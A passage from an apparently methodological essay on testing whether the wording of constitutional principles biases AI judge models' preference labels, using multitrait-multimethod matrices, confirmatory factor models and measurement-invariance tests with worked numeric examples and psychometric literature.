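Wording can still have an effect when the criteria are met. With construct loadings of 0.7 and constructs that correlate at 0.3, wording could account for up to 34 per cent of the variance before the correlations between different constructs in the same wording exceeded 0.49. The size of the effect is therefore more useful to report than a pass or fail. The wording variance is the correlation between different constructs in the same wording minus their correlation in different wordings: 0.307 − 0.147 = 0.16 in the first case and 0.565 − 0.075 = 0.49 in the second. The heterotrait-monotrait ratio cannot show this, because it averages same-wording and different-wording correlations together. Resampling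 whole user messages gives an uncertainty interval for the difference.

The matrix can also fail for reasons unrelated to wording. If an overall impression raises the correlation between constructs from 0.3 to 0.7, two principles for different constructs in the same wording correlate at 0.49 × 0.7 + 0.16 = 0.503, which is above 0.49. The matrix then fails one of the criteria even though the wording loadings are still 0.4. The balanced response pairs described earlier reduce this problem.

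The analyst should also report the difference separately for each wording form. If only the negative principles shared a wording factor, as in the earlier examples, correlations across constructs would be 0.307 within the negative form and 0.147 within the other two. The average of 0.20 would not show that the effect came from the negative principles. Averaging also treats the wording effect as equal for all negative principles, whereas a model that estimates method factors can let it vary.

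*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023), an early study of language models, left out the comparison within one method. The researchers gave 18 models two questionnaires that measure the same five personality traits, one with 300 items and one with 44. Each model answered under 1,250 prompts, which took the place of human respondents. Each prompt combined one of 50 short self-descriptions with one of five instructions and one of five ways of presenting the answer options.

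For GPT-4o, scores for the same trait correlated at 0.90 between the questionnaires, on average 0.48 higher than the correlations between different traits. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the same-trait correlation was 0.84, but the difference was 0.28, below the 0.40 that the team required. Models without instruction training had same-trait correlations near zero.

Serapio-García and colleagues measured discriminant validity only with correlations between the two questionnaires. These cannot show whether different traits correlate more strongly within one questionnaire, which is how the wording problem showed up in the second worked case. They also used the same 1,250 prompts for both questionnaires. If some ways of presenting the options push a model towards agreement, they do so in both questionnaires, much as a fixed response order makes unrelated principles correlate. The study is a useful precedent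 for the method, but it used older models, which answered as characters rather than judging responses.

### A possible wording factor in a 2026 questionnaire

A trait measured only by statements that point in one direction can't be separated from a tendency to agree. This problem may have affected a more recent questionnaire, from *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026). Contreras wrote 240 statements about how AI assistants behave, about half of them reverse-keyed, so that agreeing meant less of the intended quality. Each of 25 models rated its agreement with every statement 30 times. A factor analysis gave five factors, and Contreras kept 100 statements to measure them.

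In the published scoring key, agreeing with any of the 29 statements for the Responsiveness factor lowers a model's Responsiveness score, while agreeing with any of the ten for Boldness raises its Boldness score. Each of the other three scales is also scored in only one direction. Some of the Responsiveness statements contradict each other. For example, one describes treating instructions as a starting point and another describes following them exactly, yet agreeing with either lowers the score.

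Responsiveness may therefore partly measure how often a model disagrees. Gemma 3 27B has the lowest Responsiveness score and the highest score for Verbosity, a scale on which agreement always adds points. Across the models, only three pairs of factors have correlations above 0.28 in absolute value, and all three correlations have the sign that a general tendency to agree would produce. One of these is the correlation of −0.63 between Responsiveness and Boldness.

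Real differences in behaviour could produce the same signs, so this doesn't prove that the factors reflect wording. Contreras acknowledges that a tendency to agree may have made the scales look more consistent. A questionnaire that measured each trait with equal numbers of statements in both directions could separate the two explanations.

The models also answered the 44-item personality questionnaire that Serapio-García and colleagues used. On its extraversion scale, they averaged 3.89 out of 5 on regular items and 3.26 on reversed items after rescoring. The scale's internal consistency was only 0.17, so Contreras kept just the regular items. This raised the consistency to 0.93 but left any tendency to agree in the scores. The largest correlation between the two questionnaires was 0.53, between Boldness and the shortened extraversion scale, and agreeing with items raises the score on both.

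Contreras calls the table of correlations between the questionnaires a multitrait-multimethod matrix, but the questionnaires measure different traits, so the table has no correlations between two measures of the same trait. The analysis also has little statistical power. With 25 models and a correction for 25 tests, a correlation had to reach about 0.59 to be significant, and none did.

The nine principles in the running example have a similar weakness because all of them are worded to select the better response. The reversed form mentioned earlier, "Choose the more dishonest response", could serve as a fourth method. If a judge always picks its favourite response, its reverse-scored answers on this method would disagree with its answers on the other three.

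### Answer formats and judge models as methods

An analyst could also treat the answer format as the method, varying it while keeping the wording fixed. For example, the judge could choose between two responses in one format and score each response separately from 1 to 5 in the other, with the difference between the scores as the label. If labels for honesty and harmlessness agree more within one format than between formats, the format itself is affecting the labels. Position bias would show up this way, because it affects choices between two responses but not scores for responses shown alone.

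Desai and colleagues found that format matters a good deal in AI benchmarks. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, excluded eight benchmarks that gave unreliable or nearly identical results, and labelled the rest with concepts such as reasoning, bias and refusal. They then correlated the model rankings from every pair of benchmarks. For reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they used a regression to compare how sharing a concept and sharing a score format (multiple choice, free text with exact matching, or free text scored by a language model) affected these correlations.

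Sharing a format predicted higher correlations more strongly (coefficient 0.275) than sharing a concept did (0.138). When the team reduced the formats to two, scored by a language model or not, the coefficient for format was 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared. Similarly, tests of gender bias and racial bias from the same benchmark agreed more with each other than tests of gender bias from different benchmarks did.

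These results are a good reason to treat answer format as a method in a study of principles, but they don't show how much format affects preference labels. The benchmarks were not a crossed design, so those that shared a format could also share other features, such as question type. The correlations also compare whole models rather than response pairs, and Desai and colleagues did not remove differences in general ability.

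Judge models can also serve as methods. If honesty and harmlessness labels agree more when they come from the same judge than when they come from different judges, the judge's overall impression or a quirk of its own is probably affecting both labels. But when every judge reads the same wording, this matrix cannot reveal a wording effect they share.

Suppose all the principles are worded negatively and several judges respond identically to the wording factor, with the earlier loadings of 0.7 on the construct and 0.4 on wording. Honesty labels from different judges would correlate at 0.49 + 0.16 = 0.65, and labels for different constructs would correlate at 0.307, whether or not they came from the same judge. The matrix would easily meet the criteria, even though about a quarter of the 0.65 correlation would come from wording. To avoid this, the analyst needs to vary both wording and judge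 and check that labels for the same construct still agree when both differ.

The behavioural ratings in Contreras's study come close to such a design. Three judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated 2,500 responses on five statements, one for each factor. Each statement had a forward and a reverse version. For Verbosity, the forward version was that the AI "provided more information than what was asked for", and the reverse version was that it provided only what was asked for. Contreras picked one version at random for each rating, and later subtracted reverse ratings from 6 so that a higher score always meant more of the quality.

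Randomizing between the forward and reverse versions protects the averages from a tendency to agree. Suppose a judge rates every statement 0.3 points too high and the correct score is 3.5. The forward version gives 3.8. The reverse version gives 2.5 + 0.3 = 2.8, which becomes 3.2 after rescoring, and the average of 3.8 and 3.2 is again 3.5. But the error only balances out across ratings and remains in each one as noise. After pooling the two versions, Contreras can also no longer use the correlations to check whether they measure the same quality.

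The ratings are public, so a reanalysis could test whether wording affects how the judges rank responses by checking whether two judges agree more when they received the same version of a statement. All three judges rated 1,499 of the responses, and any two should have received the same version about half the time. This test would be closer to AI feedback than the self-descriptions are, because the models were judging responses, although they scored them one at a time instead of choosing between two.

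### A misreading shared by every wording

Suppose the judge takes "honest" to mean "hedged" and favours whichever response contains more qualifications. It might do so whether it is asked which response is "more honest", which is "less dishonest" or what an honest person would say. The three sets of labels would then agree because they contain the same mistake.

If all three principles load 0.7 on hedging and not at all on honesty, they still correlate at 0.49. If they load 0.5 on each, and the two qualities are unrelated, the correlation is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. Both correlations would count as agreement on honesty in the matrix, which can show that several wordings measure the same thing but can't show whether that thing is what the developer intended.

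*Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) has the same limitation. It proposes representing a model's outputs as points in a space and treating paraphrasing, translation and other changes to the prompt as methods. It measures instability under paraphrase as the average distance of the outputs from their centre. For a judge whose log odds for one response are 1.2, 0.9 and 0.3 under three wordings, the centre is 0.8 and the average distance is 0.33. A misreading that lowered all three values by 1 would move the centre but leave the distance at 0.33.

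Sakhawat and colleagues present a framework and report no experiments of their own. The cells of their matrix contain suggested metrics, not measured correlations, so the matrix provides no evidence of how strongly wording affects language models. They also list instability as a trait but define it as the displacement that the methods cause, which makes it hard to separate trait from method as Campbell and Fiske intended.

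One way to look for a shared misreading is to add the suspected rival as a fourth construct, with principles such as "Choose the response that is more hedged". Desai and colleagues did something similar with BBQ, a test of social bias. One question describes two people who go to the gym and asks which is strong, though the text does not say. A model can fail by relying on a stereotype or by reasoning badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more with rankings from reasoning benchmarks than with those from other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95 per cent interval 0.07 to 0.23).

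The same subtraction needs a different interpretation when the judge misreads all the honesty principles in the same way. If the judge reads both "honest" and "hedged" as hedging, "more honest" correlates at 0.49 with other wordings of honesty and with wordings of hedging, so subtracting the honesty correlation from the hedging correlation gives zero. If the judge understands both words and the two qualities correlate at only 0.2, the hedging correlation is about 0.10 and the difference is −0.39. An analyst should therefore worry about a result near zero as well as a positive one.

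The other check compares the judge's labels with people's. Suppose human honesty labels load 0.8 on honesty. Their correlation with the judge's labels would be 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 if the judge's labels measured honesty, but 0.56 × 0.2 = 0.11 if they measured hedging instead.

### How different the methods should be

Campbell and Fiske wanted the methods to be as different as possible, because error that two methods share looks like agreement on the construct. In the running example, the positive and person forms are fairly similar, since both contain the plain adjective "honest". If their wording factors correlate at 0.5, "more honest" and the person form correlate at 0.49 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.57. The correlation would be only 0.49 if the wording factors were uncorrelated, even though the judge would follow honesty equally well in both cases.

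A wording that avoids the word altogether would be a stronger test. For honesty, it could be "Choose the response that would leave the user with fewer false beliefs". If the judge associates "honest" with hedging, its labels might change with this wording but not between "honest" and "dishonest". But the new wording may also change the principle's meaning, because it would count an innocent mistake against an honest answer.

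Using several language models doesn't necessarily make the methods independent. In Contreras's study, verbosity ratings averaged across the judges still correlated at 0.87 with the number of words in the responses, compared with 0.44 for human ratings.

On Responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only at 0.18 with human ratings, although the judges' and human ratings correlated at 0.59 with each other. Contreras suggests that language models may share an idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like. The evidence is weak because it comes from 25 models and one test that was barely significant (p = 0.042) before correction for multiple comparisons. Still, it is a good reason to include human labels as one of the methods, even if only for a few hundred response pairs.

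When methods differ greatly, low agreement between them is hard to explain. Besides the 240 direct statements, Contreras wrote 60 scenarios in which models chose what they would do, covering the same 12 intended qualities. The models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07. The formats may have prompted different behaviour or measured different qualities. Each quality had only five scenarios, so details of particular situations could also have affected the scores.

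For principles, a gradual series of wordings is easier to interpret. It could begin with "more honest" and "less dishonest", continue with a description that avoids both words, and end with human labels. If agreement falls sharply at one step, the analyst can examine the response pairs whose labels changed and ask annotators whether the meaning changed too.

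## Fitting a model with a separate factor for wording

Subtracting correlations in a multitrait-multimethod matrix gives one average wording effect for a group of principles. Confirmatory factor analysis can estimate the effect for each principle and test whether a wording factor is necessary to explain the labels. The analyst decides in advance which principles depend on which factors, fixes all other loadings at zero, and checks how closely the model reproduces the observed correlations.

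No published study seems to have fitted such a model to labels from matched wordings of principles. Most of what researchers know about these models comes from questionnaires, where they have debated for decades whether a wording factor is real.

### Four models for nine principles

The simplest model for the running example has three factors, one for each construct:

tᵢⱼ = λⱼCᵢ + eᵢⱼ

The residuals are uncorrelated, so principles j and k should correlate at λⱼλₖ if they share a construct and at λⱼλₖφ if they don't, where φ is the correlation between the two constructs. In this model, similar wording adds nothing to the correlation between "less dishonest" and "less harmful".

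The second model keeps this equation but lets the residuals of principles with the same wording form correlate. The extra correlation between "less dishonest" and "less harmful" is then a free parameter, and the model doesn't specify its cause.

The third model explains the extra correlation with a factor for each wording form:

tᵢⱼ = λⱼCᵢ + γⱼWᵢ + eᵢⱼ

The wording factors add γⱼγₖ to the model's covariance between two principles with the same form, or γⱼγₖψ if the forms differ, where ψ is the correlation between the wording factors.

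The fourth model, from Eid's *A multitrait-multimethod model with minimal assumptions* (2000), uses one wording form as a reference and has wording factors only for the other two.

| Model | Free parameters | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Constructs only | 9 loadings, 3 correlations between constructs | 24 |
| With correlated residuals | the same 12, plus 9 residual correlations | 15 |
| With three wording factors | the same 12, plus 9 wording loadings and 3 correlations between wording factors | 12 |
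| Eid's model | the same 12, plus 6 wording loadings and 1 correlation between wording factors | 17 |

The degrees of freedom equal the 36 observed correlations minus the number of free parameters. A good fit is stronger evidence for a model with more degrees of freedom, because the model could have failed to fit in more ways.

With only three constructs, the second and third models are hard to tell apart. Each wording form has three residual correlations, and three wording loadings can reproduce any three positive values exactly. To test whether a single factor accounts for the correlations, the analyst needs a fourth construct, which gives six residual correlations per form but only four loadings.

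### Testing whether the labels need a wording factor

The constructs-only model is nested in the second model, because fixing the residual correlations at zero turns the second into the first. The analyst fits both and compares their chi-square values, which measure the gap between observed and reproduced correlations. If wording has no effect, the two values should differ by about the number of added parameters.

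In the earlier case, the constructs are uncorrelated, all nine principles load 0.7 on their construct, and the three negative ones also load 0.4 on a wording factor. With log odds for 1,000 response pairs, freeing the three residual correlations between negative principles should lower chi-square by about 150, when a drop of 7.8 would be significant at the 5 per cent level. The usual rules for choosing the number of factors missed this wording factor because its eigenvalue was only 0.71. The confirmatory test detects it easily because the analyst has specified which residuals may correlate.

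With choices, the expected drop is still ample but nearer 50 or 60, because a tetrachoric correlation has roughly 2.5 to 3 times the sampling variance of an ordinary one.

One way to estimate such a model from choices is to use the frequency of every possible pattern of labels. Nine yes-or-no labels have 2⁹ = 512 patterns, so 1,000 response pairs average about two per pattern, which is too few for a reliable test of fit. Twenty-seven principles would produce about 134 million patterns.

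Limited-information methods need much less, typically only the frequencies for single items and for pairs of items, as *Random Item Response Data Generation Using a Limited-Information Approach* (Suh, Bonifay and Cai, 2025) explains. For nine principles, there are 9 + 36 = 45 of these frequencies. The analyst usually fits the model to tetrachoric correlations by weighted least squares, which gives more influence to correlations that are estimated more precisely. Chi-square values from this method need a correction before the analyst subtracts one from another, and the standard errors must allow for response pairs that share a user message.

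A significant drop shows only that the negative principles share something the constructs don't explain. The judge may be relying more on its overall impression when it applies them, so the analyst should also check the correlations between positive and negative principles for different constructs, as described earlier.

### Why the model with three wording factors often fails

The third model looks like the natural choice, but it can have many solutions that fit equally well. The multitrait-multimethod matrix in the previous section contained only three different correlations between principles: 0.49, 0.307 and 0.147. If all construct loadings are equal and all wording loadings are equal, the model has four unknowns, and three numbers can't determine four. Both of these solutions reproduce the whole matrix exactly:

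| | First solution | Second solution |
|---|---|---|
| Construct loadings | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Wording loadings | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Correlation between constructs | 0.30 | 0 |
| Correlation between wording factors | 0 | 0.48 |

Wording accounts for 16 per cent of the variance in the first solution and 31 per cent in the second. Collecting more response pairs would not show which is correct, because the two solutions predict identical data. Subtracting correlations in the matrix gives 0.16 in both cases because the difference equals γ²(1 − ψ), the wording variance that the forms don't share. Anything that all three wording forms share can be mistaken for a correlation between constructs.

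David Kenny and Deborah Kashy described this failure in 1992. *Multitrait-Multimethod Information Management* (1999) summarises their argument that most real data are likely to lie close to the special case in which the model has no unique solution. Unequal loadings help in principle, but Kenny describes a dilemma in which larger loadings tend to produce impossible estimates and smaller ones leave the factors barely identified.

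Models with method factors often run into estimation problems, in both published and simulated data. *Estimation problems in the block-diagonal model of the multitrait-multimethod matrix* analysed 18 published matrices and found problems with all but one. In *Confirmatory Factor Analyses of Multitrait-Multimethod Data*, Marsh and Bailey fitted a model with method factors and one with correlated residuals to 255 matrices built from real data and 180 from simulated data. The model with method factors reached a proper solution for only 24 per cent of the real matrices and 22 per cent of the simulated ones. In the other cases it failed to converge or gave impossible values, such as a negative variance. The model with correlated residuals reached a proper solution for 99 and 96 per cent.

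Kenny warns that even when the estimates look good, the model tends to attribute trait variance to the method factors. An analyst studying principles would then overestimate the effect of wording.

Models with correlated residuals can also fail to give a proper solution. Marsh, Scalas and Nagengast (2010), in *Longitudinal Tests of Competing Factor Structures for the Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale*, simulated ten items for a single construct, five worded positively and five negatively. When they let the residuals correlate within both groups, only 324 of 500 samples gave a proper solution, even though that model had generated the data. When they let the residuals correlate within only one group, all 500 did. An analyst with principles for only one construct should therefore let residuals correlate only among the negatively worded principles.

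### One wording form as the reference

Eid avoids the problem by giving up the idea of a construct measured free of any wording. With the positive form as reference, the model is:

positive: tᵢⱼ = Tᵢ + eᵢⱼ

negative: tᵢⱼ = λⱼTᵢ + γⱼNᵢ + eᵢⱼ

person: tᵢⱼ = λⱼTᵢ + γⱼPᵢ + eᵢⱼ

For the honesty principles, T is the judge's expected label under "more honest", meaning the average its labels would approach over endless runs. N is the part of the expected label under "less dishonest" that can't be predicted from T, and P is the corresponding part for the person form. N and P are uncorrelated with T by definition, so the analyst doesn't have to assume that they are. Eid proved that the model has a unique solution with at least three constructs and three methods, even when all loadings are equal.

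The drawback is that the result depends on which form is the reference. Suppose again that only the negative principles have a wording effect, with loadings of 0.4. If the positive form is the reference, the wording variance of a negative principle is 0.16, which is correct. If the negative form is the reference, that form predicts 0.49²/0.65 = 0.37 of the variance of 0.49 in a positive principle's expected label. The model then counts the remaining 0.12 as an effect of positive wording, although the positive principles have no wording effect.

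If both forms have an effect of that size, the negative form's wording variance relative to the positive one is 0.65 − 0.37 = 0.28. This number describes the contrast between the two forms and can't be divided between them. A developer who wants to know what would change if the constitution said "less dishonest" where it now says "more honest" needs that contrast, and the current wording is the obvious reference.

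One of Eid's examples treats wording as the method. In it, 531 people answered three questions about their behaviour in the sun last summer and their plans for the next: whether they tried to get a dark tan, avoided the sun, or often sunbathed. The model with a factor for every wording gave improper solutions. Eid's model fitted well, and in both random halves of the sample it fitted best with the dark-tan question as the reference.

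After recoding, the avoidance question correlated at 0.38 with the suntan question, compared with 0.69 for the sunbathing question. This may be a wording effect, since the avoidance question is the one worded in the opposite direction. But people also avoid the sun for reasons unrelated to tanning, such as fear of skin cancer, so the questions may measure different things. Eid describes method effects here as differences in the "semantic formulation" of the items, which covers both possibilities. A wording factor for "less dishonest" could also reflect either the wording or a difference in what is measured.

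### The dispute over negatively worded self-esteem items

The longest argument over a wording factor concerns the Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale, one of the most widely used psychological questionnaires. Some of its ten statements are positive, such as one about being a person of worth, and others are negative, such as one about feeling useless at times. Rosenberg intended them all to measure a single quality, but exploratory analyses often find two factors, one for each wording. Some researchers interpreted the negative factor as a real second dimension, self-deprecation, and others as an artifact of the wording.

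If self-deprecation is a separate quality, it should have its own causes and consequences. In an early test, Carmines and Zeller (1979) correlated both factors with 16 outside measures and found no significant differences between the factors. Marsh (1996), in *Positive and Negative Global Self-Esteem*, fitted confirmatory models to 13 outside measures and schoolchildren's answers to a seven-item version of the scale, with four positive items and three negative ones. The results favoured one meaningful factor plus a method effect, mainly among the negative items.

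It is less clear which items produce the effect. In *Question Wording Effects in the Assessment of Global Self-Esteem*, Dunbar, Ford and colleagues (2000) tried to replicate Marsh's analysis with two samples of adults and the full scale, and argued that the positive items produce a method effect. According to Marsh and colleagues, much of the disagreement arose because most studies tested only a few of the possible models. Marsh's own 1996 study left out models with separate wording factors.

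Marsh and colleagues compared eight models on answers from American boys (2,213 at the start) who completed a ten-item self-esteem questionnaire four times between tenth grade and the year after high school. They judged fit partly by the Tucker-Lewis index, which is near 1 for a good model and penalizes extra parameters. At single time points, the one-factor model scored only 0.70 to 0.75. The model with two correlated factors scored 0.94 to 0.96, and the model with a self-esteem factor plus two wording factors scored 0.96 to 0.97. The differences between the better models were too small and inconsistent to choose among them.

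When all four occasions were analysed together, the model with self-esteem and two wording factors now fitted best, with a fit index of 0.977, against 0.965 for the model with two kinds of self-esteem. The wording factors were also stable, with correlations of about 0.4 to 0.65 between occasions. Fixing these correlations at zero made the fit worse, raising chi-square by 407 for 12 fewer parameters. Marsh and colleagues concluded that wording effects are lasting response styles.

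In the first wave, the four negative items loaded only 0.22 to 0.32 on self-esteem but 0.47 to 0.55 on the negative wording factor. On average, the wording factor explained about four times as much of their variance as self-esteem did. The same pattern would be alarming in a set of principles, but it also makes it less certain that the factor reflects wording. All the negative items are about self-esteem, so the factor they share could be self-deprecation. Stability over time would not rule this out, because a real trait would also be stable.

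Evidence from more than one construct is more useful here. In 2006, DiStefano and Motl analysed the self-esteem scale together with a questionnaire on anxiety about one's physique. They found negative-wording effects in both, and the two effects correlated significantly. Self-deprecation alone explains this correlation less easily. The effect was also associated with personality measures, including fear of evaluation and self-consciousness, and they suggested that it may be a response style. The personality results are ambiguous, since a self-deprecating person might well score high on both measures.

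This is a reason to test several constructs, each with both positively and negatively worded principles. If the only wordings were "more honest" and "less dishonest", a factor for negative wording might reflect a real distinction between being honest and not deceiving. That explanation becomes less likely if "less harmful" and "less unhelpful" also load on the same factor.

### Which human explanations apply to judge models

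Careless reading is a common explanation for wording factors in questionnaires. *Careless Responding to Reverse-Worded Items* (Woods, 2006) examined whether relatively few careless respondents could influence a confirmatory factor analysis. A small calculation shows how they might.

Suppose most people score one standard deviation above the middle of a scale, and 10 per cent answer reversed items as if they were ordinary ones. After rescoring, that 10 per cent score two standard deviations below everyone else on every reversed item. This alone adds a covariance of 0.1 × 0.9 × 2² = 0.36 between any two reversed items, whatever they are about.

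A judge model could make the same kind of mistake by reading "less dishonest" as "dishonest" and choosing the wrong response. But if the analyst chooses at random which response to call X, the average label is at the midpoint, so reversing some labels creates no such gap. If the judge misreads "less dishonest" on a random tenth of pairs, that principle's correlations with the other honesty principles fall to 80 per cent of their former size. The false factor could return if the analyst codes labels by whether they match the human choice, because most labels are then 1. It could also return if the judge misreads several negative principles on the same pairs, because their labels would then be wrong together.

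Other explanations for wording effects in people don't apply directly to a judge model. Fatigue and boredom during a long questionnaire aren't a concern if each principle has its own call. A tendency to agree can't affect a choice between (A) and (B), though a preference for one symbol or position can have a similar effect, and agreement could matter if the judge answers yes or no. Fear of evaluation has no direct counterpart because the rows of the data are response pairs, not people. The analyst can instead check whether the wording factor is related to features of the pairs, such as a difference in length or in the number of qualifications.

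Difficulty with negation is a more plausible parallel. In 1986, Marsh studied children aged seven to eleven and found that positive and negative items meant to measure the same thing were almost uncorrelated among the youngest but correlated at about 0.6 among the oldest. Within each school year, children with better verbal skills also handled the negative items better. If judge models have a similar problem, negative principles should have higher loadings on their constructs in stronger models than in weaker ones.

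An analyst can also check whether the wording factor is stable by estimating it from two sets of runs with separately drawn response orders or, better, from two different sentence frames. If the factor appears in only one frame, it reflects that frame's phrasing more than negative wording.

### Consistency can rise as validity falls

Analysts who don't fit a factor model often judge a set of items by Cronbach's alpha, of which KR-20 is the version for yes-or-no items. For k items,

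alpha = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the summed score)

Suppose six principles all concern honesty, and the analyst sums the judge's tendencies under them to get one honesty score for each response pair. Each principle has a variance of 1 and loads 0.7 on honesty. Negative principles also load 0.4 on a wording factor.

With three positive and three negative principles, the variance of the sum has three parts:

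honesty = (6 × 0.7)² = 17.64

wording = (3 × 0.4)² = 1.44

residual = 3 × 0.51 + 3 × 0.35 = 2.58

The total variance is 21.66, so alpha is 6/5 × (1 − 6/21.66) = 0.87, and honesty accounts for 17.64/21.66 = 81 per cent of it. If all six principles are negative, the honesty part stays at 17.64, but the wording part grows to (6 × 0.4)² = 5.76 and the total to 25.5.

| Set of six principles | Alpha | Honesty | Wording | Residual |
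|---|---|---|---|---|
| All positive | 0.85 | 85% | 0% | 15% |
| Three positive, three negative | 0.87 | 81% | 7% | 12% |
| All negative | 0.92 | 69% | 23% | 8% |

The set with the highest alpha is the worst measure of honesty. Alpha rises whenever the principles have more in common, whether honesty or phrasing. It equals the honesty share only in the first row, where wording has no effect.

Adding more negative principles moves alpha towards 1 but can't raise the honesty share above 0.49/0.65, or 75 per cent. With equal numbers of positive and negative principles, the limit is 92 per cent, because only half the principles contribute to the wording part.

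Solís Salazar (2015), in *The dilemma of combining positive and negative items in scales*, found that mixing positive and negative items seriously reduced the scales' internal consistency, and considers mixing a remedy worse than the problem. That may be true if the negative items confused people. But alpha would also drop if mixing had removed a shared wording effect, as it does from the third row of the table to the second.

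With only the six negative principles, every pair would correlate at 0.65, and a single factor with loadings of 0.81 would fit perfectly. We know the 69 per cent only because the example specifies the loadings.

### Models that fit almost anything

Models with extra factors can fit data that contain no such structure, which is one reason to distrust a wording factor. Bonifay and Cai (2017), in *On the complexity of item response theory models*, tested this by fitting five models to 1,000 random data sets. According to the slides for Bonifay (2016), *Rethinking Complexity in Item Response Theory Models*, they made the data by giving a random weight to each of the 128 possible answer patterns for seven yes-or-no items.

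The exploratory factor model and the bifactor model tended strongly to fit any data they were given. A bifactor model has one general factor for all items and additional factors for groups of items, so a model with one construct and separate factors for positive and negative wording is one example. The single-factor model fitted least often, although it had 21 free parameters and the others had 20. Counting parameters, as most fit indices do, therefore doesn't fully correct for a model's flexibility.

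Bonifay, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing the fitting propensity of factor models*, extended the test to 10,000 random correlation matrices for 16 variables. Three bifactor models, each with 48 parameters, met the chosen standard of fit in 42, 35 and 30 per cent of the matrices. The model with the fewest group factors fit most often, because each of its group factors covered more items and so could absorb more of the leftover correlations. In the running example, wording factors for all three forms cover 9 of the 36 correlations, while a single factor for negative wording covers only three.

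The study also included a model with a reference group of items, of the kind that Eid later developed. It met the standard roughly a quarter of the time, about as often as a model with correlated factors and the same number of parameters, but the matrices for which each model met it only partly overlapped. This is somewhat reassuring for analysts who choose between the two models by their fit.

Other researchers dispute how serious the problem is. In 2022, Bader and Moshagen fitted common factor models to three million random matrices and attributed the differences in flexibility almost entirely to the number of parameters. Bonifay and colleagues reply that the models in that comparison had different numbers of parameters, so it could not isolate the effect of structure. But Bonifay and colleagues used a very loose standard of fit, which with 1,000 observations would allow chi-square values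 in the thousands that no analyst would accept. Their results show which models are more flexible, but not that a wording factor will usually fit noise well by ordinary standards. The random matrices also included many patterns that matched principles would be unlikely to produce.

An extra factor can improve a model's fit even if it is meaningless, so an analyst can control for this by testing meaningless factors as well as wording factors. There are 27 ways to pick one principle for each of the three constructs. In three of these sets, the principles share a wording form. The other 24 mix forms, such as "more honest", "less harmful" and the person form for helpfulness. The analyst adds a factor for each set, one at a time, to the constructs-only model and records how much the fit improves.

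All 27 models have the same structure and the same number of parameters, so the negative set can't come first just because its model is more flexible. If wording made no difference, that set would have about a 1 in 27 chance of coming first. If the wording factor is real, sets with two negative principles should show a smaller improvement. Fitting the model on half of the user messages and checking it on the other half also helps, as Eid did to choose a reference.

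### Principles that define a standard

A more basic objection is that a developer may write principles to define honesty, whereas a factor model treats them as measures of it. The model assumes that a difference in honesty between two responses leads the judge to give similar labels under several principles. But if a constitution defines honesty as not lying, admitting uncertainty and disclosing conflicts of interest, these three need not correlate at all. A response can be truthful and still overconfident. Dropping the principle with the lowest loading would then change what the developer means by honesty, although the low loading would suggest that the principle was a poor measure.

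This objection seems right for whole constitutions. It is a good reason not to select principles by their loadings, and it also applies to the network clusters in *C3AI*. It applies less to the nine principles in the running example, because "more honest" and "less dishonest" are not meant to be two components of honesty. A developer who treats them as interchangeable is claiming that they should produce the same labels, and fitting the model tests that claim. If a wording was meant to add something, the analyst should treat it as a separate construct.

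Even then, the analyst doesn't have to believe that a quantity called honesty exists inside the judge and causes its answers. Geiser, Koch and Eid discuss this question in *Data-Generating Mechanisms Versus Constructively-Defined Latent Variables in Multitrait-Multimethod Analysis*, a reply to a simulation study that generated data from separate trait and method factors. The study found that models with correlated residuals or a reference method gave partly biased estimates of how the traits relate to other variables. The bias matters if trait and method factors are the real causes of the data. Eid's model defines its factors from expected scores, so they have a clear meaning whatever the causes are.

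This definition suits judge models better than people. A person's expected answer is partly hypothetical, because nobody can answer the same question a thousand times without remembering it. An analyst can give a judge the same principle and response pair as often as the budget allows, each time in a fresh context, and estimate the expected label directly. The wording factor then summarises measurable differences between expected labels.

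## Testing measurement invariance across judge models and prompt formats

A factor model describes how one judge applies the principles in one prompt format. When developers switch to a newer judge model or revise the prompt, they need to know whether "more honest" still relates to honesty in the same way, and whether a wording factor they found with the old judge also affects the new one. Tests of measurement invariance address this by comparing the factor model's parameters across judges or formats.

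### One definition and four levels

The standard definition comes from the psychologist William Meredith, who published it in 1993. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write it as

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

X is an answer, ξ is the hidden quality, g is the group and F is a probability distribution. For any given amount y of the quality, answers must have the same distribution in every group. With preference labels, X is the label under one principle, ξ is the difference C in quality between the two responses, and g is the judge model or the prompt format. If response A is more honest than B by one standard deviation, every judge should choose A with the same probability. Invariance allows judges to make mistakes as long as they all make them equally often.

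Analysts usually test for invariance in steps, adding one set of equality constraints at a time. The last column of the table gives the number of constraints added at each step for an analysis of log odds with nine principles, three constructs and two judges.

| Level | What must be equal | What it allows | Extra constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which principles depend on which factors | Speaking of the same constructs | – |
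| Metric | Loadings | Comparing how constructs relate to each other or to features such as length | 6 |
| Scalar | Thresholds (intercepts for log odds) | Comparing average labels | 6 |
| Strict | Residual variances | Treating single labels from different judges as interchangeable | 9 |

Requiring equal loadings adds six constraints rather than nine because the usual model lets each construct's variance differ between groups. Requiring equal intercepts also adds six because each construct's mean may differ between groups.

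Many survey researchers consider scalar invariance sufficient. *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder* (2025), which tests a scale for problematic chatbot use across genders and nationalities, treats the factors as comparable once scalar invariance holds. A developer who mixes labels from two judges in one training set has reason to want strict invariance, because the preference model learns from individual labels.

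If the model includes a wording factor, the metric test should include its loadings too. A principle worded as "less dishonest" could load 0.7 on honesty for two judges, but also load 0.4 on negative wording for only one of them. The wording effect would then be specific to that judge, and replacing the judge would remove it.

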